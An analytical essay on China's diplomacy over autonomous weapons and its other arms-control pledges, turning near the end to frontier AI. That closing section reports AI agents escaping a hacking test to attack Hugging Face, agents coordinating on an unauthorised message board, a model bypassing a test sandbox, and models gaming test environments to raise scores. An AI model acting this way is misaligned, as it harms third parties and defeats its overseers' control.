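In its readout of the 2026 summit, the Foreign Ministry listed principles close to those of the declaration's supporters. It said that weapon systems should "always remain under human control" and that countries should give up the pursuit of absolute military advantage. The head of the delegation, Li Chijiang, also said that China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces but would not engage in an arms race with other countries. The promise to avoid an arms race means nothing until somebody defines the term, and another government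 might call China's continued adoption of military AI an arms race.

The ministry did not explain in the readout why China stayed out. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered several reasons, some about the declaration's text and others about China's interests. Jin thought that terms such as "responsible use" were vague and that the declaration did nothing to offset the lead of the countries that had started earlier. He also wrote that China is catching up quickly and needs room for its own research, development and deployment.

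Vagueness alone doesn't explain why China didn't sign, since it could have proposed sharper wording. A wish to keep development free fits the record better, because China's 2018 proposal covered only use and its papers defended access to technology. However, this is a journalist's analysis, and Jin also offers an explanation that applies to both powers, which is that each fears the other would cheat because nobody can verify compliance. A government with that fear might still accept a limit that came with inspections.

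### The elements agreed in September 2026

The Geneva negotiation is harder to interpret than a vote. The expert group worked mostly in private and adopted everything by consensus, so China's influence on the outcome is visible at only a few points.

The group adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, or early Saturday morning by the later accounts of French and American delegates. The dates differ because the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had "stopped the clock" so that the session could run past its deadline. Presenting the result the following week, he said that the text characterised the weapons, affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies, required human judgment and control, and included steps to reduce risk over a weapon's life and measures on responsibility. The group called these "elements of an instrument".

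Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. In the last days of the negotiations, American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours editing the draft and removed the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Neither account mentions China among the states that weakened the text.

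A state that wants to protect its freedom of action can state its reservations on the record, as Türkiye did in the last formal session before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the elements created no new obligations, that the work should not lead to a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report limited research, development or industry. No other delegation accepted the chair's invitation to speak. China made no similar reservation in that session, though it may have raised its concerns in private consultations, where a delegation can change a text without leaving a record.

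China did make some concession by letting the report pass, because it had to accept a description of autonomous weapons based on what a system can do, which is wider than China's own five characteristics. The legal concession was small, because the group adopted the description as a working one and left its legal effect open.

The agreement also met at least half of the condition that China had set. In October 2025 the Chinese delegation said that states should seek consensus on "working characterisations" and on "the scope of the regulation" before negotiating a binding instrument. Eleven months later the group had adopted a working characterisation by consensus. An analyst can therefore check whether China's position changed in response.

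### What China asked for next

China had two chances to answer that within days, when the parties met to prepare the Review Conference. In the general debate, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026), its delegate favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped for a "commonly acceptable" plan for the expert group's next phase. In the later debate on autonomous weapons, China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached through consensus.

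Other delegations used their speaking time to say what the mandate should be. Sri Lanka wanted an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, Panama wanted a sixth protocol, and Austria warned that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. France asked for a mandate to "discuss" a future instrument. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new limits and that the group should remain a place for discussion.

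China stood between these camps. It said that it wanted new rules, which Russia did not, but it did not ask for negotiations as Austria did. It also did not repeat the word "binding" from its speech of the year before, though the absence of one word is weak evidence when the speeches were very short and the records are machine transcripts, partly of interpreters. Its phrase about a mutually acceptable mandate was close to Russia's call for one "acceptable to all". A diplomat in a consensus forum can use such a phrase even while hoping that no mandate will be acceptable. In the transcripts, China does not say that its conditions had now been met.

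### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties arrived on 16 November with two timetables already proposed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Campaigners wanted the same, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out on behalf of three organisations. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

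After Russia's procedural fight over observers and a final all-night session, the parties agreed to extend the talks by two years. The expert group has until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Anews reported that the group may also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was also half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* in the Los Angeles Times.

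Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) named the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents of binding rules, and the Associated Press named Russia and the United States. The Guardian gave the fullest account of China's position. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, which both relayed the Guardian's report, European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

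Readers should treat that sentence as a lead to check. "Support or openness" could mean anything from demanding a treaty to not ruling one out, and neither report relaying the claim quotes a Chinese delegate. The same article also lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye, all NATO members, among the states that opposed a binding law, so a government could apparently appear in both groups. Iran, the other surprising name, had abstained alongside China a month earlier. The safest summary is that journalists did not see China obstructing the conference and heard something from its delegation that sounded favourable. China's own words would be in the UN's recordings of the public sessions.

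It is also unclear what China did about Russia's obstruction. In September its delegation had asked for the conference to review comprehensively how states were carrying out the convention. The procedural dispute prevented that review, as Nakamitsu complained, so Russia's conduct denied China something it had asked for. A public objection from Beijing would be good evidence that it wanted the conference to succeed. The diplomats who spoke to The Guardian criticised Moscow but did not mention China helping either side.

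### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that China has consistently wanted the same thing since 2016: a binding protocol on a narrowly defined class of weapons, made by consensus within the CCW. Its statements of 2016, April 2018, 2022 and 2025 all contain some version of this. It kept to that forum whether the talks were going well or badly. It did not block the September elements, stayed off the lists of opponents in 2021 and 2026, and did not join the United States, Israel and North Korea in voting no. On this reading, the abstentions mean that China dislikes the Assembly's wording or involvement but does not oppose the aim.

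The other reading is that China supports a treaty because another state is sure to block it. In 2018 five military powers had already rejected new law. In 2021 Russia, India and the United States were openly sceptical, and in 2026 Russia did most of the blocking. China could praise a treaty in each of those years with little risk of having to sign one. Its support has also become more conditional as a treaty has come closer. In 2016, with no negotiation in sight, China backed a protocol without any condition about timing. By 2025, when the group was drafting elements, China said conditions had to be "mature" first. In New York, where no state can block, China has declined to vote for what it supports in Geneva.

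China's abstentions count against the idea that it was simply seeking approval. The resolution is non-binding and passes anyway, so a yes vote would have won China easy approval from most of the non-aligned world without committing it to anything. The abstentions also fit badly with enthusiasm for a treaty.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state sincerely seeking a CCW treaty would abstain in New York 50% of the time, and a state relying on others to veto one would abstain 60% of the time. An analyst who began at even odds would, after seeing one abstention, put the chance that the state is relying on others' vetoes at about 55%. A further abstention made for the same reason would hardly change that estimate. The votes are worth recording, but they can't settle whether the state sincerely wants a treaty.

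China's growing list of conditions is better evidence for the second reading. The best evidence for the first is the agreement of 4 September, when China could have held out for its five characteristics but did not. Both readings may be partly true, since a government can sincerely prefer a narrow treaty, feel no urgency about getting it, and find it convenient that Moscow takes the blame for delay. That combination explains the record better than either reading alone, because it accounts for both the steady wording and the lack of effort behind it. China is not known to have pressed a reluctant military power to accept its proposal.

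China's consent has never been the last obstacle to a binding text. As long as Russia refuses any such text, Beijing does not have to decide whether to accept one.

### What the sessions of 2027 and 2028 could show

The previous mandate gave the expert group ten days of formal meetings a year. If the new one does the same, delegations will have about twenty days to write an instrument and say what legal form it should take. Only some of China's choices in those sessions would help distinguish between the two readings.

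The most direct test is which legal form China supports. The group can recommend a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between. China has said that it supports a binding instrument in due course, so it could submit a written paper calling for one. This would also put in writing the stronger commitment that it has made only in speeches. If China proposes leaving the question until later, or says nothing while Russia argues for a declaration, that would support the second reading.

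A delegate from any country could also test the pledge by asking China, in an open session, which conditions it still considers immature. A government with real conditions should be able to list them and say whether the working characterisation of 2026 satisfies the first. If the list changes each time states meet an item on it, China is using the conditions to delay. China may reply that the characterisation is provisional and its scope still open. That would be a fair answer in 2027, but a poor one by the end of 2028.

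China's conduct during the drafting will also provide evidence. Delegations that lost the references to design and development in September will probably try to restore them. China has urged restraint in developing AI weapons since at least 2021, so it has reason to support that effort. If it stays silent, that would suggest it never meant its advice about restraint for a legal text. If China reintroduces its five characteristics as conditions that a weapon must meet together, it will be trying to narrow what it accepted in 2026.

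The clearest evidence would come from a change in the Russian or American position. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation, unlike the Russian one, had looked for a way to reach consensus in November, and the United States also said that Presidents Xi and Trump had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. If the United States accepted a binding text and Russia dropped its objections, China would have to agree or block the agreement itself. Signing a narrow protocol quickly would suggest that China's support had been steady, while finding a new reason to wait would suggest that it had relied on others to block a treaty.

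Some events would provide little evidence for either reading. If frustrated governments take the subject out of the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as they did for cluster munitions, China will almost certainly stay away. Both readings predict that, because China has always said that the CCW is the right forum and would lose nothing by staying out. Another abstention in New York would also provide little evidence. A vote in favour would be new, and a vote against a call for negotiations, after China has said for years that it supports a treaty, would be the strongest single piece of evidence that the support was never real.

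## Compare with other states' pledges and China's other arms pledges

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons covers only their use, applies to very few weapons and would require Beijing to give up little. This one case can't show that China usually makes arms pledges this way, because other explanations fit the same facts. Most military powers may avoid strict limits on a weapon they expect to need. Autonomous weapons may also be unusually hard to limit, since software has civilian uses and inspectors can learn little from looking at a drone.

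Two comparisons help distinguish these explanations. If other military powers have restricted themselves just as little on autonomous weapons, the narrowness of China's pledge isn't specific to China. If China has accepted much stricter limits on other weapons, narrow pledges aren't a fixed Chinese habit either.

### Other military powers on autonomous weapons

The United States has written the most detailed public rules for its own forces. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This covers both the Harpy and a warship's close-in gun. Designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal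 development begins, and again before troops receive them.

The directive therefore covers development, which China's proposal does not, but it bans no type of weapon. It exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when a military need is urgent. A later secretary of defense can rewrite the whole policy.

Internationally, the United States weakens its commitments by making them non-binding, as with the instrument it suggested in 2026. In 2025 it opposed a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI whose main practical step was a three-day meeting, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology.

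Russia rejects any new law on autonomous weapons. But it submitted papers on defining these weapons in April and August 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). So a delegation may work on a definition without wanting a rule that uses it.

Britain, like China, narrowed its pledge through its definition of autonomy. For years it declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and classed anything simpler as automated, so no weapon of the time qualified as autonomous. On 16 April 2018, three days after China's statement in Geneva, a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments. Britain has since changed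 its position, calling weapons unacceptable if they select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement.

France had also used a narrow definition. In a 2016 paper it described lethal autonomous weapons as having no human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. This description is close to two of China's five characteristics.

| State | Definition | Activities covered | Legal form | Weapons forbidden |
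|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Five characteristics | Use | Proposed binding protocol | Few or none that exist |
| United States, 2023 directive | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Development, fielding and use | Internal order; prefers non-binding guidelines abroad | None by type |
| Britain, until about 2021 | Understands higher-level intent | Development and possession | National policy, with no support for a treaty | None that existed |
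| Russia | Working definitions offered in 2018 | None | Rejects new law | None |

A narrow definition is fairly common among military powers. China's position in 2018 was unusual because it combined such a definition with a call for a binding treaty. No other permanent member of the Security Council wanted new law. China was also the only one of the four states in the table to limit its pledge expressly to use. Its willingness to accept a binding treaty counts in its favour, but less so when the treaty would cover weapons it doesn't have.

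China also left it to others to push for the treaty. In August 2018, four months after China called for a protocol, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Reaching Critical Will doesn't list China as a co-sponsor. China may have disliked the proposal's scope, which covered ethical concerns and human control more broadly.

By November 2026 the European positions were harder to classify. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Guardian counted France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, named both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The two governments might support talks on a binding text but prefer a declaration as the outcome, though only their national statements could confirm this.

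### No first use of nuclear weapons

China's oldest restraint pledge also limits only use. Since its first nuclear test in October 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", as the State Council Information Office puts it in its 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. China also promises never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none.

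China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first covers every nuclear weapon and does not depend on its rivals promising the same. China offered the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994 and repeated the idea in 2024, but it has kept its own promise without waiting for them. The United States and Russia both reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. India, which made a similar promise later, added an exception for biological and chemical attacks.

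China gave up little by pledging no first use of nuclear weapons in 1964, when it had just exploded its first device and could not have won a nuclear exchange with either superpower. It gives up more today, because a government with several hundred warheads could threaten to use one if it were losing a conventional war, over Taiwan for instance. Beijing has kept the same wording even though the pledge now limits it more, so the pledge is better evidence of its intentions than it was in 1964.

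Nobody can verify China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first before a war, and China has never faced a situation where first use would have been tempting. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described some ambiguity about when the policy applies, and some Chinese officers have publicly discussed exceptions, such as a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. Beijing denies that there are any exceptions.

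The pledge also leaves China free to build more nuclear weapons. In November 2025 an American delegate accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Beijing responds to such accusations by separately promising to keep its arsenal at the "minimum level required for national security". That promise contains no number, so an outsider can't show that China has broken it.

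### Nuclear testing

A ban on nuclear tests is different because it limits development. A state that can't test finds it harder to design new warheads and to be sure that they work. China stopped testing in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The other four powers also signed. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) dates their last tests to 1990 for Moscow, 1991 for Britain, 1992 for the United States and 1996 for France.

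Stopping nuclear tests was a sacrifice for China. By the usual counts it had carried out 45, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so stopping preserved the American lead in test data. (The white paper claims that China conducted the fewest tests of any nuclear-weapon state, but Britain also conducted 45.) China reduced its disadvantage by completing a series of tests before it stopped.

During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used in excavation. It later made the same argument about autonomous weapons, that limits should not restrict civilian technology. China gave way in 1996, on the understanding that states could reconsider the exemption at a review conference. It also pushed for a high threshold for approving on-site inspections, and the treaty requires 30 votes in a 51-member council.

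The treaty has never taken effect because several states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States told the First Committee in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification and cast the only vote against that year's resolution supporting the treaty. China says it wants the treaty in force soon, but has not ratified it in thirty years. It could win credit by ratifying alone, at little risk, since the treaty still would not take effect.

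Whether China has kept its moratorium is now in dispute. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The United States says that China muffled the 2020 explosion by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. The United States later released data from a seismic station in Kazakhstan that had picked up a tiny tremor on the day of the alleged explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, NPR).

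China called the charge "outright lies" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, according to the AFP report on Space War. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, who said its monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. But Small Wars Journal's *Testing “On An Equal Basis” or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026) explains that the two seismic events of that day were far smaller than the explosions the system can reliably identify. A very small, muffled test would also have produced no clear detection, so Floyd's statement is weak evidence that no test took place.

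The American charge is also hard to check. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), by the Polish research institute PISM, no other government had confirmed it by 17 February 2026, though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts. In a fuller version of the analysis, PISM (2026) noted that the treaty permits experiments without a nuclear chain reaction, which an observer might mistake for a test. PISM doubted that anyone could settle the question without on-site inspections, which are available only once the treaty is in force. China's compliance is therefore best listed as "disputed".

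### Biological and chemical weapons

China has accepted complete bans on biological and chemical weapons, including their development. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, nine years after the treaty took effect, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, days before it took effect.

Both treaties define the weapons broadly. The chemical convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and is held in suitable types and quantities. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons but still lets companies make pesticides. In Geneva, China has argued that a broad definition of autonomous weapons might hamper civilian technology, but in the chemical convention it accepted a broad definition that protects civilian work by exempting permitted purposes.

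The two treaties differ most in how compliance is checked. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared military sites and civilian chemical plants. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, more than any other member, including 508 of civilian industry, according to China's State Council Information Office. The total partly reflects the size of the country's chemical industry. Still, Beijing has let foreign inspectors into civilian plants hundreds of times to look for evidence of a banned weapon. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's undeclared site, but none ever has, and nobody knows how China would respond.

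China benefited from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty obliges Japan to pay for destroying the large quantities of chemical weapons that its invading forces left in China, which Beijing says have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. Membership also spared China's growing chemical industry the restrictions that members place on trade in some chemicals with non-members. Chemical weapons were of little use to China because it already had nuclear ones, although it had run a chemical weapons programme and declared former production sites when it joined.

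The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and China now calls for a binding protocol with a verification mechanism. In October 2025, Ambassador Shen Jian described such a mechanism as the best way to ensure compliance and build trust (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, so China has been able to ask for one with little prospect of hosting inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump promised to develop an AI-based verification system for the treaty, which gives diplomats a way to find out which inspections Beijing would allow.

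The American government disputes China's compliance with both treaties. Its review covering 2021 found that China had not met its biological commitments. It reached no conclusion on the chemical ones, because of Chinese research into pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins with possible military uses, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Three reports later, the U.S. State Department (2025) still had an entry on China under the biological convention. China says that it fulfils both treaties rigorously. The American findings come from a rival and rest partly on secret intelligence, and research on defences against a toxin can look much like research on using it.

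### Landmines

China accepted the weaker of two landmine treaties. The stronger one, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and requires members to destroy their stocks. China has not joined it, and neither have the United States, Russia and India. China argues that it may need mines to defend its long land borders.

China accepted the CCW's amended protocol on mines in 1998. The protocol allows armies to keep using mines but requires, among other things, that mines be detectable with ordinary mine detectors and that those scattered from aircraft or guns destroy or disable themselves. China postponed some of the technical requirements for up to nine years, as the protocol allowed. Its army had to change or retire older mines, but it did not give up mines altogether.

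Since 1998 China has also given demining training, equipment or other assistance to more than 40 countries, and its peacekeepers have cleared over 21,600 mines and unexploded munitions, according to its State Council Information Office. This work is useful, but it doesn't limit China's own forces.

China has voted in past years for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the Ottawa Convention, although it won't join the treaty. The 2025 resolution passed by 159 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. The roll call would show whether China voted for it again. China's past votes for the resolution suggest that its abstentions on autonomous weapons reflected more than reluctance to sign a treaty.

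### Human control over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported this in their readouts, but it is an understanding between leaders, with no signed text and no way to verify compliance.

Two months earlier, China had declined to join the declaration at the Seoul summit on military AI, in which about 60 states pledged human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reported. That pledge covers more than the final decision and could include the software that warns of incoming missiles or suggests targets. Beijing accepted the narrower wording in a bilateral deal with its main rival, but this one episode isn't enough to tell whether it did so because of the wording or the partner.

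The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted in December, took note of the 2024 affirmation and went further, demanding human control and oversight over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies saying that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

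China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The three Western powers said the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. China again refused less firmly than its rivals but accepted no more than they did.

China gives up little by keeping the 2024 understanding. The Communist Party keeps command of nuclear forces highly centralised, and its leaders have no obvious wish to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American leaders probably don't either. The understanding might still be useful in a crisis, since each side has some reason to believe that a person is making the other side's decision.

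### Treaties China drafted and treaties it joined

China's own proposals restrict its forces less than some of the treaties it joined. In 2018 it called for a ban on using autonomous weapons, and its draft on mutual no first use covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty, updated in 2014, against placing weapons in outer space and using force against objects there. The proposed treaty doesn't ban developing or stockpiling ground-based missiles that can hit satellites, and China had tested one in 2007. The development bans China accepted came from negotiations in which other states also set the terms or, in the case of the biological convention, from an existing treaty.

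The white paper also sets conditions much like the one China attached to a treaty on autonomous weapons. It says that all nuclear powers should join multilateral disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", and favours new legal instruments on cyberspace when conditions permit. For nuclear weapons, at least, China names the main condition, which is that the countries with the largest arsenals make deep cuts first. In early 2026 its ambassador called it "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to demand that China join three-way talks with Washington and Moscow, Newsday reported. Observers can tell whether the United States and Russia have met that condition, even if they disagree with it, but China has named no equally clear test for autonomous weapons.

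China's choice of forum follows a similar pattern. Its State Council Information Office calls the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the "only appropriate forum" for a treaty ending the production of nuclear explosive material. The Conference works by consensus and has been deadlocked for most of the time since the 1990s. China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not announced an end to its production of such material for weapons.

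### The commitments side by side

The cost column below is a judgment about what China had to give up at the time, and another analyst could rate several entries one step higher or lower.

| Commitment | Activities covered | Definition | Verification | Cost when accepted or proposed | Record and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, proposed 2018 | Use | Very narrow | None mentioned | Very low | No treaty exists to comply with |
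| Blinding lasers, 1998 | Use and transfer | Narrow, but it covered a Chinese product | None | Low | No confirmed breach |
| No first use, 1964 | First use; any use or threat against non-nuclear states | All nuclear weapons | None | Low, but rising since | No breach; doubts about exceptions |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Test explosions | Any nuclear explosion | Worldwide sensors; inspections only once the treaty is in force | Moderate to high | United States alleges a test in 2020; China denies it |
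| Biological weapons, 1984 | Development, production, stockpiling and transfer | Broad, by purpose | None | Probably low | United States alleges breaches; China denies them |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use | Broad, by purpose | Declarations and inspections | Moderate, mainly from inspections | 701 inspections; American doubts about research |
| CCW rules on mines, 1998 | Use and transfer, with technical standards | Broad | Reports by states | Low to moderate | No major dispute |
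| Ottawa ban on mines, not joined | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | All anti-personnel mines | Reports by states; fact-finding missions | High, if China joined | China has no obligation |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | The decision to use | All nuclear weapons | None | Low | Outsiders can't check |

China has sometimes accepted limits on development, broad definitions and foreign inspectors, since the Chemical Weapons Convention includes all three. Its proposal on autonomous weapons most resembles its no-first-use pledge and the 2024 understanding, which cover how a state will act in war but leave it free to build weapons in peacetime.

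### When China accepted costly limits

Three of China's commitments, the biological and chemical conventions and the halt to nuclear tests, restrict development in peacetime. In each case, China's main rivals accepted the same legal limits before China did or at about the same time. The United States and China both ratified the chemical convention in the last week of April 1997. The United States and Russia stayed outside the treaties on anti-personnel mines and, later, cluster munitions, and so did China.

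Low military value might explain part of this, because a nuclear power gains little from chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't explain the halt to nuclear tests, because China needed tests more than the United States did. Verification that applies to everyone doesn't explain all three agreements either. The chemical convention has it, the test ban has only part of its verification system in operation, and the biological convention has none. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of that convention, so a rival's signature without inspections gave little assurance.

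That leaves rivals' acceptance as the condition that fits best, but the evidence is thin. If China had only a 50% chance of accepting each development ban that its rivals had also accepted, it would still accept three out of three one time in eight. With a 37% chance, it would do so about one time in twenty.

There are also too few cases to separate the conditions. The three conditions, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, but the five treaties cover only about four. For example, no case shows what China does when a weapon has little value and its rivals refuse a ban. States rarely accept a strict treaty while their main rivals refuse one, so the condition about rivals may describe governments in general. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the Ottawa Convention because Russia, their likely enemy, had never joined.

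The three acceptances also came between 1984 and 1997, when China was weaker and wanted a place in international institutions. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 and ratified a protocol on illicit firearms in 2023, but those agreements regulate trade and trafficking and do not limit China's own arsenal. But states have negotiated few new bans on major weapons since 1997. China may have become less willing to accept limits, or it may have had fewer chances to accept them.

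China has accepted a ban on developing biological weapons without inspections, but it had little reason to want those weapons. It has never accepted such a ban on a weapon its army is eager to have. A binding limit on autonomous weapons that covered development and that the United States and Russia also accepted, but that nobody could verify, would therefore be a new kind of commitment for China.

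## Ask what differs between weapons and frontier AI

China's record on autonomous weapons suggests that it will support limits on frontier AI in general terms, but exclude development from them, define the restricted systems narrowly and wait for its rivals to act. This reading could be too harsh or too lenient, because frontier AI differs from weapons in ways that could lead China to accept stricter or looser limits, or make the same promise more or less valuable.

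### Who the danger threatens

An autonomous weapon mainly threatens the enemy, but a model that escapes control starts out inside its developer's computers and may first harm the developer or others in the same country. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, they attacked another American company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Beijing also treats "political security", meaning the Communist Party's hold on power, as the foundation of national security. An AI system that tells millions of people things the party forbids, or that acts online without orders, threatens that security even if no foreign enemy is involved. China therefore has reasons to limit AI that don't depend on what its rivals do, and in this respect it is too harsh to judge its AI pledges by its position on autonomous weapons.

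But a government that fears its own models will probably control them at home, which it can do without promising foreigners anything. Chinese officials also fear other countries' models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This is the ordinary fear of a rival's weapon, and it can be an argument for catching up. A longer version of the report, published in The Standard under the same title, says Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Officials who believe this have little reason to slow training.

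Useful and dangerous abilities are also harder to separate in a model than in a weapon. An army can add a recall command to a drone swarm and keep nearly everything it wanted from the swarm. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article from December 2026, points out that breaking into computers is "just coding aimed at someone else's systems", and that a model that codes by itself can help build its successor. Companies are selling the same skill that worries regulators. A Chinese pledge to limit that skill would mean giving up something valuable, so it would be much better evidence of restraint than the weapons pledge.

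### Where the danger arises

The Hugging Face attack began in a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. That same month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software safely) at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Straits Times.

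In both cases, people were testing the models. A pledge that covered only the use of dangerous models could leave such tests unrestricted, as China's Geneva proposal did for weapons tests. Weapons tests go wrong too, but a drone that malfunctions on a test range soon runs out of fuel, while software that reaches the internet can keep running. An analyst who gives a use-only pledge on AI the same modest value as one on weapons is therefore being too lenient.

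Chinese regulators have noticed the problem. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in 2026. A box in the framework describes models that exploited flaws in their test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems. The framework also has a chapter of safety guidance for model research and development. The guidance is voluntary, but it shows that Beijing is willing to address the development of AI, although its proposed weapons ban left development out. Judging China's AI pledges by its position on weapons may therefore be too harsh on this point.

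Danger also continues after release, because most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. AISI said in July 2026 that after publishing weights, a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that others can remove its safeguards. Beijing could not keep a promise about how people use a published model, since copies run on computers all over the world. It would have to limit publication or training instead.

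That would mean giving up something useful. Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect open models and adapt them for defence. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), to analyse the July attack after more tightly restricted American models proved less helpful.

### Who builds the systems

A Chinese promise about weapons binds the Communist Party's army, which works largely in secret, but private companies build most of China's frontier AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides these companies into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. They need the state's permission to offer public services, but they also want foreign users, so they show their products to the world.

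Outsiders can learn far more about a Chinese model than about a Chinese weapon. No foreign government can run the software of the GJ-11 combat aircraft, but American officials ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on their own rented chips and tested it. A Chinese company that broke a limit on published models would have a good chance of being caught. Judging such a limit as skeptically as China's position on autonomous weapons would therefore be too harsh, because promises that others can check deserve more trust.

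The companies' involvement also makes a pledge more expensive. The Chinese government has positioned AI as a tool for economic growth, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint. Armies keep their budgets when they give up a weapon, but a start-up that can't release a better model may lose its customers and investors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have little money to survive a long pause. A pledge to limit AI would mean giving up income as well as military potential, so reading it like a pledge on weapons is too lenient.

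Some companies also work for the army, so a limit on civilian AI training would slow some military contractors too.

### Who is ahead, and what chip controls do

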